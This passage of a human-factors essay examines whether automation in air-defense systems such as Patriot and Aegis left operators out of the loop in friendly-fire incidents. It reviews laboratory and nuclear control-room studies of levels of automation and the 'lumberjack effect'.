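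Hawley's two accounts of this shootdown differ on whether the track was a real aircraft. In 2011 he wrote that the system had misclassified the Hornet as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that the track was false and that the jet was simply in the wrong place. An alert operator might have noticed that a misclassified jet didn't move like a ballistic missile, but with a false track the operator had no object to identify and would have had to suspect the radar. The later account is more detailed and explains more, including why Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

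### Was anyone failing to pay attention?

General Vane began his 2004 email about boredom and panic by asking, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews, a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and "unwarranted trust in automation". At his request, Hawley and a team from the Army Research Laboratory spent most of that summer and fall reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

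They blamed two things. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to supervise the result, without considering whether people could do that job. Crews had then relied on the automation more than it deserved. The team was careful not to put too much of the blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do. (It had trained them largely through rote drills.)

Poor vigilance, meaning a failure to notice a rare signal, does not explain the two shootdowns well. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track in time to fire at it, and the RAF board did not list inattention among its contributory factors. In the other shootdown, the tactical director noticed the false missile and began preparing for it. The errors were about what a symbol meant and what the crews' own weapon would do next, which Endsley would place at Levels 2 and 3. Vane's other two complaints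 explain the shootdowns better. A long, quiet watch may still have left the crews less prepared to doubt the screen, but that would be a problem with what they were thinking about, and telling them to stay alert would not have fixed it.

Hawley plausibly interprets the crews' trouble as out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, but nobody in 2003 froze the screens and asked the operators what they understood. There is also no comparison group. A crew with the same training, seeing the same symbol, might have fired on the Tornado even if it had authorized engagements by hand all week. If CSET's account is right, the crew that fired was more or less authorizing engagements by hand.

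### How far to trust a man who predicted it

After the shootdowns, Hawley gave his 1992 warning, an unpublished paper, to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

A warning written eleven years earlier is better evidence than an explanation given afterward. But a prediction that automatic mode will lead to trouble is hard to prove wrong if it doesn't specify when or how often. The warrant officer also read the warning already knowing what had happened, and any reader who knows that will find the passages that came true. Hawley accuses the Army's board of hindsight bias, but his own remark that the shootdowns were "incidents waiting to happen" is open to the same charge.

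The 11 engagements that U.S. Patriot units carried out in the invasion are too few to give a reliable rate of friendly fire. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. That is 18 percent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The 18 percent also measures how often an engagement hit a friendly aircraft, rather than how often a friendly aircraft in Patriot's view came under fire. The second rate must be far lower, since the sky was full of coalition aircraft.

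Other investigators support parts of his account. The RAF board, which had no stake in his 1992 paper, criticized the same habit of trusting the system. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", and faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. CSET adds that the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, so the crews' reliance on it was official policy.

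Hawley also reports that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the test script and operators faced situations they hadn't trained for. This could be his best evidence, because testers know what each track was and can count the mistakes, but he gives no counts.

### What Patriot soldiers rank as dangerous

The 29 soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed put less blame on trust in the machine than Hawley does. Each soldier ranked the eight problems by sorting cards, with the worst scoring 8 and the mildest 1. The researchers left three participants out of the full set of averages:

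| Problem | What the card meant | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of the system | Not knowing how it works, what its limits are or how one's own actions affect it | 6.9 |
| Failure to combine critical information | Not finding, understanding or using what situation awareness requires | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role | Not seeing how one's job, the system and the tactical situation fit together | 5.1 |
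| Attentional tunneling | Fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest | 4.8 |
| Insufficient mode awareness | Not knowing what the system is doing or what it should do next | 4.3 |
| Track identification | Trouble identifying a track when the information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | Accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought | 3.0 |
| Double-hatting | Managing the system's settings and fire control at the same time | 2.8 |

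Most soldiers ranked automation bias low. They said the Army had stressed its consequences so heavily in training that they would not simply go along with the system in a firing decision. The Army had changed its training after 2003, so the low scores may mean the change worked. They may also mean people judge their own complacency poorly, like the drivers who felt more aware under automation but were slower to notice hazards. Highly experienced soldiers were less confident and said operators could still rely on the system too much in other ways. Scores for this card varied more than for any other, from 1 to 8.

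Soldiers ranked system understanding so high because they thought the other skills came from it. An operator who knows how the system works can notice when its output looks odd and question it. One who has learned only procedures may know which setting to change after a certain message but not what the change does. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they understood about the system, often on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment.

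They connected lost awareness to the same gap. One of their examples was an operator who doesn't recognize that something in the environment is affecting the system, which fairly describes a crew that mistakes radar interference for a missile. In this view, an operator accepts a bad recommendation mostly because he can't tell that it is bad. He would look just as biased to an investigator, but telling him to be skeptical wouldn't help much, because he wouldn't know what to doubt.

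The scores are relative and don't measure how often automation bias occurs. Ranking eight cards always produces an average of 4.5, so a 3.0 means only that soldiers thought other problems were worse. Some of the lower-ranked problems also occurred in 2003. Soldiers thought track identification was manageable as long as they followed procedure, but said it could become difficult when a crew lost its primary communications and had to use secondary methods. The Tornado battery, whose own equipment hadn't arrived, was also relying on a substitute. Some soldiers dismissed mode awareness because training covered it, while others ranked it high because a mode error could end in friendly fire, as the tactical director's did.

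None of the cards was about vigilance, so General Vane's question can't be answered from the ranking. Drzymala and colleagues did list vigilance among the skills a crew needs. Deployed crews typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, but they rarely practice such long watches beforehand.

### When the captain makes the decision

The case of the cruiser USS Gettysburg suggests that automatic firing may not be the main problem, because its crew made the decision to fire. At around two in the morning on 22 December 2024, the ship fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two men in one jet ejected before the missile struck. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

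The Gettysburg's Aegis combat system can fire automatically, much like Patriot. But CSET writes that the Navy has traditionally preferred human decisions, and several sailors help identify each track. Navy investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision and called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy heavily redacted the investigators' report before releasing it in December 2025, so the public record of the engagement is incomplete.

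The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the combat information center couldn't help him regain it. Air Force Times (2025) describes how this happened. The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defense, which surprised the captain enough that he called his superiors. Later, observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were still in the air, labeled "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

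Equipment problems made this mistake easier to make. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

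Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

As in the Tornado case, a friendly jet was returning without a usable IFF reply, the crew had a poor connection to people who knew more, and everyone expected missiles. If those conditions can lead a human decision-maker to fire, they could explain the Tornado shootdown without automatic mode, which offers an alternative to Hawley's theory. But the Gettysburg's crew also depended on automation. Its members judged the jets from a picture that computers had assembled, and investigators criticized them for relying too much on its accuracy. Although a human made the final decision to fire, the crew did not have an independent view of the earlier steps.

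U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames factors that have little to do with automation: too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up firmly when something looks wrong). The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

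Crews can also make mistakes when the system's information is accurate. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, according to CSET, but the crew misread the information under stress and reported that it was descending. Requiring a human to decide would not have prevented this error or the one on the Gettysburg, where the crew trusted bad information.

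### Claims from the Gulf

The newest claims about automatic mode concern the 2026 war with Iran. In March 2026, The Times of London compared Gulf air-defense crews unfavorably with Ukrainian ones in an article that RUSI lists as *Lessons US and Gulf could learn from Ukraine’s air defence warriors* (2026). According to Kyiv Post's summary, analysts suggested that Gulf crews often leave their systems in automatic mode and take cover, while Ukrainian operators stay at their posts and control engagements manually.

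This is an unconfirmed suggestion about why the two groups' results differ. UNITED24 Media says crews did it "sometimes" rather than often. The Ukrainian outlet iPress presents it as a supposition by the newspaper's analysts, alongside criticism from unnamed Ukrainian officers, and doesn't identify any battery or unit that operated this way. All three retellings rely on a single article, so they don't corroborate one another. Ukrainian officers know Patriot well, but they were in the region as advisers and had a reason to present their own methods as better.

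The claim that Ukrainian crews fire manually has more support. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rewrote the Patriot playbook* (2026) cites New York Times interviews with air-defense commanders, who said they switched to manual mode to avoid wasting interceptors on cheap drones. RBC-Ukraine quotes Yehor Cherniev, a member of parliament, saying much the same. "Manual" here probably means semi-automatic mode. Operators may also be assigning identities to tracks by hand, which CSET lists as a separate option.

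The Ukrainians say they fire manually because they are short of missiles. Deciding whether each target is worth a missile may also keep an operator thinking about the tracks. But these reports don't measure awareness or compare how often the two groups misidentify aircraft, so we can't tell whether manual firing makes Ukrainian crews less likely to shoot down friendly aircraft.

If some Gulf crews did take cover, vigilance and complacency are irrelevant, because nobody was monitoring the system. Sheltering can still be sensible, because air-defense sites are targets, and iPress reports that drones hit radars that had stayed in one place for a long time. But a crew can't veto a bad launch from a shelter. It would first have to return to the controls and work out from scratch what was in the sky.

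## Do intermediate levels of automation keep operators in the loop?

Intermediate levels of automation can keep operators in the loop, depending on which part of the job the operator keeps. They are meant to leave him enough of the task that he keeps thinking about the situation and can take over quickly when the automation fails. Kaber and Endsley offered this as an alternative to automating whatever the computer can handle and giving the operator what is left over. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) still described intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and help their awareness.

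The FAA, the U.S. aviation regulator, likewise tells designers in a design standard to give users "relevant and meaningful tasks" at every level of automation, because people can't stay aware of a system if they are passive. The best-known experiment on intermediate levels only partly supports this rule.

### Four functions, ten levels

Sheridan's ten steps mostly describe who chooses an action and who can stop it. Endsley and Kaber instead divided a task into four functions. Monitoring means scanning the displays to see the system's state. Generating means coming up with options or strategies, selecting means choosing one of them, and implementing means carrying it out.

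A human, a computer or both together can perform each function, which gives 81 possible combinations. Endsley and Kaber chose ten of these for work such as flying, air traffic control and operating remote machinery, where several tasks compete for attention and time is short. At level 1 a human does everything, and at level 10 the computer does. These are some of the levels in between:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
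|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Action Support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A higher level of automation doesn't always mean less human involvement in every function. From level 7 to level 8, the human loses the final choice but regains a share in generating the options. Someone who wants to keep an operator "more involved" therefore has to specify in which function.

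Patriot's automatic mode is closest to level 9, the specific arrangement labeled "supervisory control." Semi-automatic mode is harder to place because the table has no column for permission. The computer proposes an engagement and the operator accepts or refuses it, so they arguably share the selection. But none of the ten levels combines shared selection with options generated by the computer alone.

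### A game with too many targets

Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels in their game of colored boxes. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes, got no credit for partly eliminating them, and lost points for letting them reach the center. There were always more boxes than they could eliminate, so they needed a strategy.

Each student completed four trials, two with sudden returns to manual control and two in which the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions. Endsley and Kaber later published the experiment in full as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The small number of trials suggests that each of the 30 students worked at only one level of automation. If so, there were three students per level, and the differences between neighboring levels could easily reflect differences between the students.

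While the automation worked, students dealt with the most targets when they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. At these levels, called Action Support and Batch Processing, they did considerably better than under manual control, and better than at levels where the computer also helped with planning or choosing. Whether the human or the computer made the final selection had little effect on performance.

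Counting the boxes that reached the center gives a different ranking. Manual control was still the worst, but the fewest boxes got through under Rigid System and Automated Decision Making. This count can differ from the number of boxes cleared because a student may clear many easy boxes while missing urgent ones. In air defense, the number that get through is usually more important, because a crew that destroys ten drones may still miss the missile aimed at its own base.

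Having the computer carry out the plan helped students while the automation worked but hindered them when it failed. Students recovered better if they had been carrying out part of the plan themselves, selecting targets one at a time. Those who had been using Batch Processing or Automated Decision Making took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer targets by hand.

At both levels, the system queued targets in advance. Kaber and Endsley thought this had drawn the students' attention to future targets and away from what was happening at the time, including the computer's failure. Similarly, a missile operator might queue six engagements and start thinking about the next wave. If the computer stops after two, four of the tracks he believes he has dealt with are still approaching.

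Batch Processing was therefore among the best levels while the computer worked but among the worst after it failed. A designer who tested only normal operation would probably choose it. Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, compared five of the levels with 30 people who also had to watch gauges as a second task. Batch Processing again produced the best overall performance, so its advantage in normal operation doesn't seem to depend on people having only one task.

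### Why two planners did worse than one

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that having the human and computer generate options together significantly degraded performance in the game, compared with leaving the task entirely to either one.

Kaber and Endsley suggested that giving students a part in generating options had overloaded them. This can't be the whole explanation, because students at the two best-performing levels generated all the options themselves. The extra work probably came from combining two plans. Suppose a student needs four seconds to make his own plan, three to read the computer's and two to compare them. Working jointly takes him nine seconds instead of four, while the boxes keep moving. (These times are invented.)

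The finding isn't entirely consistent, since Automated Decision Making also used joint generation and was one of the two best levels at keeping boxes away from the center. The game also gave students little reason to question the computer's suggestions. Doing so could lose them time, and because every box was a target, there were no friendly aircraft to protect.

Joint planning might be worth the delay in a real engagement if the operator has information that the computer lacks, such as when the strike aircraft are due back. If he has only the symbol and the missing IFF reply that the computer has already assessed, he will spend several seconds reaching the conclusion already on his screen.

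### Understanding more but recovering slowly

SAGAT scores differed significantly between levels of automation only on comprehension questions, such as which targets had priority and what remained to be done. Students understood the situation better when the computer selected the targets or helped select them. Oddly, this was true even under Full Automation, when the students had nothing to do.

Endsley and Kiris had found the opposite in their navigation experiment, where people who kept more control lost less awareness. The results may differ because of how busy people were. Kaber and Endsley reasoned that students who had to plan and choose had less time to look at the targets. People comparing three roads on a screen don't have this problem, because the roads stay still.

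The 1999 article also reports lower workload when the computer did the selecting, which fits this explanation. In Kaber's dissertation, however, the level of automation affected awareness but had little influence on workload, so workload is probably only part of the reason.

If better understanding led directly to faster recovery, the levels with the highest comprehension should have coped best with failures. Three of the levels show that this didn't happen:

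| Level | Targets handled in normal operation | Comprehension | Recovery after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Support | Among the most | Lower | Better |
| Batch Processing | Among the most | Lower | Worse |
| Automated Decision Making | Fewer | Higher | Worse |

Students using Automated Decision Making understood the game better than those using Action Support, but they recovered less well when they had to take over. A student who knows which box matters most still won't eliminate it until he notices that he now has to do it himself.

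Awareness may still help recovery. The experimenters measured the two in separate trials, so we can't tell whether students who understood more at the moment of a failure recovered faster. The failures were also mild, because they changed who did the work but the boxes stayed visible and were still targets. Comprehension should matter more when the failure is a wrong label on a friendly jet, because the operator has to understand the situation to notice the failure.

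No level of automation in the experiment was best for normal performance, comprehension and recovery at once, so designers still face a difficult trade-off. A level that gives operators time to take in the situation may leave them out of practice at acting, but if they have to keep acting, they may be too busy to understand what is happening.

### Which part should the computer do?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work slightly differently, into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage, so a system might gather information by itself but leave every decision to a person.

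The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Designers first consider the likely effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

The usual advice drawn from the model is to automate the gathering and analysis of information more freely than decisions and actions, especially when mistakes could do serious harm. One reason is that operators who receive good information but still have to decide must think about what it means. Another is that designers can test whether an analysis is accurate. If a program rates each of 100 tracks as 80 percent likely to be hostile, about 80 of them should turn out to be hostile. If the program also fires on all 100, about 20 aircraft that weren't hostile will be lost, and no test of accuracy can show whether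 that loss is acceptable.

In the box game, students benefited from automated implementation and understood more under automated selection, which seems to contradict this advice. But the students selecting a box only had to decide which target to eliminate first, while a Patriot crew also has to decide whether a track is a target at all. The game is therefore better evidence about ordering engagements in a raid of confirmed missiles than about authorizing an attack on an aircraft whose identity is uncertain.

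For engagement, "information automation" also combines gathering information with analysing it, and these two stages caused different problems in 2003. The battery that shot down the Tornado had too little information, and automatic sharing of the wider air picture might have saved the aircraft. But the battery's computer had automated the analysis too completely, presenting a loose match as a firm identification. The advice to automate information freely suits the first problem but could make the second worse.

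A sensible design might collect every available report automatically, show the evidence for and against each classification, and leave doubtful decisions to the crew. It would still calculate the intercept and guide the missile itself, since nobody could do that by hand in time. The stage model helps to describe such a design but doesn't prove that a crew would perform well with it. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that frameworks of levels are much use to designers of highly automated systems.

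### Permission or veto?

Patriot's semi-automatic mode follows management by consent, in which automation acts only after a person approves. Its automatic mode follows management by exception, in which automation acts unless a person objects.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend requiring operator consent in weapon systems because giving it requires the operator to stay actively engaged. They make an exception when the time available is close to zero, which includes the ballistic missile attacks that led crews to use automatic mode. Both worked for a company that specializes in designing systems around their users, and their essay proposes experiments but doesn't report any.

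An operator who is asked for consent may give it without thinking. If CSET is right about the Tornado, an operator approved that engagement. Cowen and Williams recognize this problem and propose that the display set out the steps of the decision, and that the operator criticize the recommendation, ask what would happen under other assumptions, and plan for contingencies. This should reduce passive approval, but it takes time that a crew may not have.

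The choice between consent and exception matters most for the tracks an operator never gets to. Suppose twelve tracks appear and he has a minute to assess them, at ten seconds each. He can assess six under either rule. The system engages the other six under exception but not under consent.

A simple calculation shows when it is better to fire by default. Let *p* be the probability that an unassessed track is friendly, *F* the harm of shooting down a friend, and *M* the harm of letting a real threat through. If every shot hits and every threat that gets through does its expected damage, firing costs *pF* on average and holding fire costs (1 − *p*)*M*. Firing is better when

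*p* < *M* / (*M* + *F*).

If missing a ballistic missile would be five times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, firing is better unless the track is more than 83 percent likely to be friendly. If missing a drone would be only a tenth as bad as shooting down the jet, firing is better only when that likelihood is below about 9 percent. Firing by default could therefore make sense for ballistic missiles but be reckless for drones.

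Crews can already act on this to some extent. The batteries in the second 2003 shootdown were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. But a rule based on target type depends on the computer's classification. When the computer classifies a jet as an anti-radiation missile, or interference as a ballistic missile, the system applies the wrong default and the crew may estimate *p* far too low.

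### What a middle level for Patriot would require

Hawley complained that a Patriot crew in automatic mode has few points where it can influence the engagement logic. A true intermediate level of automation would have to provide such points, so that a crew could change part of an engagement without taking back control of all of it.

Before a raid, the crew could decide which targets the system may fire at without consent. They might allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles arriving from a certain direction, but require consent for anything near the route friendly jets use to return. The computer would handle the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to the operator. If ten of the twelve tracks in the earlier example were clear, the operator would need 20 seconds to assess the two doubtful ones, instead of two minutes for all twelve.

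This division also avoids some of the trouble with joint planning, because the operator and the computer work on separate tracks. But the computer has to identify which tracks are doubtful. The Tornado met the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a program that referred tracks to the operator only when they failed to meet those criteria would have treated it as a clear case. At least some of the rules should therefore depend on other facts, such as how close a track is to a friendly route, regardless of its symbol.

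The rules would need to change with the battle. On the night the Gettysburg fired on its own side's jets, commanders had reassigned some strike aircraft to air defense, so a rule based on the original return times would have been out of date. Planning ahead could also have the same effect as the queued boxes, with operators thinking about their plan for the next wave when they should be looking at the present one.

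The crew would also need to be able to stop fire on one track without disarming the battery. The launcher precaution in 2003 blocked every launch, including any against a real missile. Holding fire on a single track would leave the other defenses working, if both the battery and the battalion station could see the hold and everyone agreed on what would release it. Otherwise, an order to resume one engagement could be misunderstood, as the order to bring the launchers to "ready" was.

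The display should also warn the crew before the automation reaches its limits, much as Bainbridge wanted. Cowen and Williams give the example of an unmanned boat that holds its position for a launch by increasing engine power, perhaps because of a strong current or seaweed around its propeller. They want the automation to report how fast it has to compensate.

Osga developed a ship-defense display that used icons to show which tasks were complete, under way or about to begin. It reduced the effort operators spent searching raw data for their next task. Someone returning to the controls could use such a display to catch up quickly. It would need to make unfinished tasks very obvious, though, because the students who did worst after a failure had apparently been looking too far ahead.

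### When there is no time for consent

An intermediate level of automation stops working when the doubtful tracks take longer to assess than the time available. If an operator needs 15 seconds per track and the last useful moment to launch is 40 seconds away, he can assess only two tracks, because a third would take him to 45 seconds. A second operator helps only if the two can divide the tracks without checking the same ones.

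For a large salvo, the crew could approve a group of engagements at once. Ten tracks rising from the same launch area on similar paths might need one careful decision instead of ten hurried ones. But if the computer groups an eleventh track with them by mistake, the crew could approve that engagement without anyone looking at the track.

Some attacks unfold faster than a person can decide, so an operator can neither consent to an engagement nor veto it in time. People can only decide beforehand whether to allow automatic fire, and against which targets.

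The crew also has to decide when to withdraw permission for automatic fire. A minute after the last missile of a salvo, friendly aircraft may be returning through the same airspace while the battery is still set to fire on anything that looks like a missile. The permission could expire after a few minutes unless the crew renewed it, which would force someone to check the airspace again first. But if it expired just before a second salvo, the crew would also have to notice that it had expired.

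## Does more automation always make failures worse?

When a crew has no time to give consent, the designer has to let the computer do more. Wickens argues that a higher degree of automation helps people more while it works, but makes them cope worse when it fails. He calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Pooled laboratory experiments mostly support him, but a study of professional nuclear crews did not, and researchers still disagree about why.

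The degree of automation depends on how many stages of a task the computer performs and how fully it performs them. A system that recommends a target is more automated than one that only identifies targets, and Patriot's automatic mode is more automated than its semi-automatic mode. Some systems can't be ranked this way. If one system analyzes tracks thoroughly but leaves the decision to the operator, and another analyzes them less thoroughly but suggests a shot, neither is clearly more automated.

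### What 18 experiments found

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published in 2014. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, and ranked the conditions in each by degree of automation, with manual control at zero. They also ranked the conditions by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless their results differed significantly. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how closely the two rankings agreed.

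Suppose operators recover from a failure in 5 seconds after using low automation, 8 after medium and 12 after high. If all the differences are significant, recovery gets worse at every step and tau is −1. Tau would also be −1 if the times were 5, 50 and 500 seconds. If the study is too small for any difference to reach significance, the study counts as zero. The analysis uses ranks because few studies reported effect sizes, so its averages show how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not by how much.

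| Measure | Studies | Average tau as automation increased | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 (better) | below 0.001 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 (worse) | 0.03 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 (lower) | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 (lower) | 0.05 |

The benefit to routine performance is convincing, but the costs are less certain. With more automation, performance after a breakdown got worse in five of the nine studies that measured it, and situation awareness fell in five of eleven. Both results come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the *p* values, to 0.06 for breakdowns and 0.10 for awareness, and neither would meet the usual 5 percent threshold. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the prediction came first, but the evidence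 for these costs is not overwhelming.

In this analysis, a breakdown means the automation stops and the operator has to do the whole task. Patriot, however, keeps running and gives a wrong answer when it labels a friendly jet as a missile. The meta-analysis counted people who followed wrong advice as having lost awareness, along with people who scored badly on direct tests such as SAGAT. This partly brings back the circularity Flach warned about, because some of the evidence for lost awareness is the error that lost awareness is supposed to explain.

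The harmful effects of automation seemed to increase most sharply when it went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that included this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her coauthors explain this with memory research showing that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read. An operator who chooses the action would therefore know more when he has to take over.

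However, only two of those six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey coauthored both. The −0.90 is a good reason to examine this boundary more closely, but two experiments from one research group can't establish that it applies to missile crews.

Hancock offers some support from a task closer to theirs. When the computer found and identified the target but pilots kept control of weapon release, they responded faster on their separate monitoring task than under full automation. He concluded that pilots should keep the release decision because they perform better with it. But this benefit occurred during normal operation, so it provides little evidence about what happens after a failure.

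Onnasch and her coauthors also doubted that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which automation had benefits but no drawbacks. They advised designers who are seriously worried about recovery from failures to keep the operator at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

### When is the extra automation worth it?

If the lumberjack effect is real, a higher degree of automation can still be the better choice, depending on how often it fails. Let *B* be the benefit it adds in each routine engagement, *C* the extra harm it causes in each failed one, and *p* the share of engagements in which it fails. The two designs break even when

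(1 − *p*)*B* = *pC*, or *p* = *B* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose *B* is 1 point and *C* is 49 points, on a made-up scale that covers both missed threats and friendly losses. The designs break even at a failure rate of 2 percent. If the automation fails in 1 percent of engagements, then over 1,000 engagements the higher degree of automation gains 990 points and loses 490, a net gain of 500.

Now suppose one failure in a hundred also destroys a friendly aircraft that the crew would have spared under the lower degree, for a loss of 10,000 points. This adds an average of 100 points to the loss from each failure, so *C* rises to 149 and the break-even rate falls to about 0.67 percent. At the same 1 percent failure rate, the higher degree now averages 500 points less than the lower.

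But in about nine out of ten such runs of 1,000 engagements, no friendly aircraft would be lost this way. The higher degree of automation would finish 500 points ahead, and its critics would look alarmist. In the remaining run, it would finish at least 9,500 points behind. An organization that judges the automation by its record so far will therefore usually overrate it.

More reliable automation helps less if it also makes the crew less ready for a failure. If the failure rate halves to 0.5 percent but *C* doubles from 49 to 98, the expected loss over 1,000 engagements is still 490 points. Wickens worries most about this case, where failures are so rare that the operator has never seen one.

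The benefit, *B*, can also be much larger than one point. In a heavy missile raid, the slower design may let through missiles that the faster one would stop. If that raises *B* to 149 points, the break-even failure rate is 50 percent, even counting the lost aircraft. A crew may therefore be right to use automatic mode during a salvo, even if leaving it on afterward would be a mistake.

*C* counts only the harm that the extra automation adds. If CSET is right that an operator approved the shot at the Tornado, semi-automatic mode didn't prevent that loss, so the loss shouldn't count fully against automatic mode. Estimating *C* therefore requires knowing how the same crew would have handled the same failure with less automation, which the experiments are meant to measure.

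### The nuclear crews who didn't fall harder

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four studies that used other people, such as air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and found little sign of the predicted pattern. But only the study of controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and the zero for it in the table means only that the difference was not significant. Another of the four studies had six participants. The table gives good reason to be cautious about generalizing from students, but it is weak evidence that the pattern doesn't occur in professionals.

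Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a more direct test, using data that the Halden Reactor Project in Norway had collected in 2002. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Each crew carried out operating procedures by hand and with three increasing degrees of computer assistance.

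The crew first tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. A new disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown each reopened the relief system, so if the crew hadn't solved the problem, the plant could lose coolant or its temperature could drop rapidly.

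According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have had less work but lower awareness, and should have handled the failure worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found that awareness rose with automation, which had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

However, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased and rated their cooperation with it as worse, according to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning about this study and three others. The slides mark both results as support for the lumberjack effect. The operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system, or they may have noticed a problem that the performance scores didn't show.

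A companion experiment in France found better routine performance with automated procedures, but again no effect on failures, awareness or workload. However, its statistics imply only about six participants, mostly engineers working alone, who didn't have to use the automated procedures. One table in the slides lists them as licensed operators, which makes the experiment look more realistic than it was.

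### Was it a fair test?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections. Their main one was that the valve stuck but the computer that helped with procedures kept working. They wanted a test in which the computer stopped or gave bad advice.

Endsley sided with them on the other four objections but not on this one. When she joined the dispute in 2024, in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, she pointed out that many real automation failures are like the stuck valve, where something happens that the automation can't handle. This seems right, and Patriot's computer didn't stop working in 2003 either. But the nuclear crews could see that their procedure had stopped, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw an ordinary symbol for an enemy missile, so we can't learn much about that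 kind of failure from the experiment.

The increase in awareness is the weakest of the nuclear results. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements of the plant's state had been, and their ratings were scored against experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that operators might have worked out by the end of the scenario what they hadn't understood during the failure.

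Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve had been a problem throughout the scenario, so operators had good reason to keep it in mind, and that the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking measure that had correlated moderately with a freeze-probe test. The correlation is some evidence for the eye-tracking measure, but the questionnaire asks operators to remember what mattered and does not record where they looked.

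Sample size is a better objection to the finding of no performance effect, since a study of eight crews could easily miss a moderate one. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding two scenarios from the same series of experiments, which they said raised the statistical power to 94 percent. The effects were still far from significant (*p* = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). This makes a large effect in these tasks unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, and a delay of a few seconds matters more to a missile crew than to a crew dealing with a slow leak.

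Endsley also thought crews would expect trouble after their first stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews hadn't just learned the solution, because some never found it and others applied it late. But a crew can expect a fault without knowing how to fix it, so the later scenarios were still poor tests of how crews respond to surprise.

The other two objections were that the researchers had discounted the operators' complaints and hadn't measured routine performance. Without that measurement, the study can't test for a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures, but it can still test whether more automation makes failures worse.

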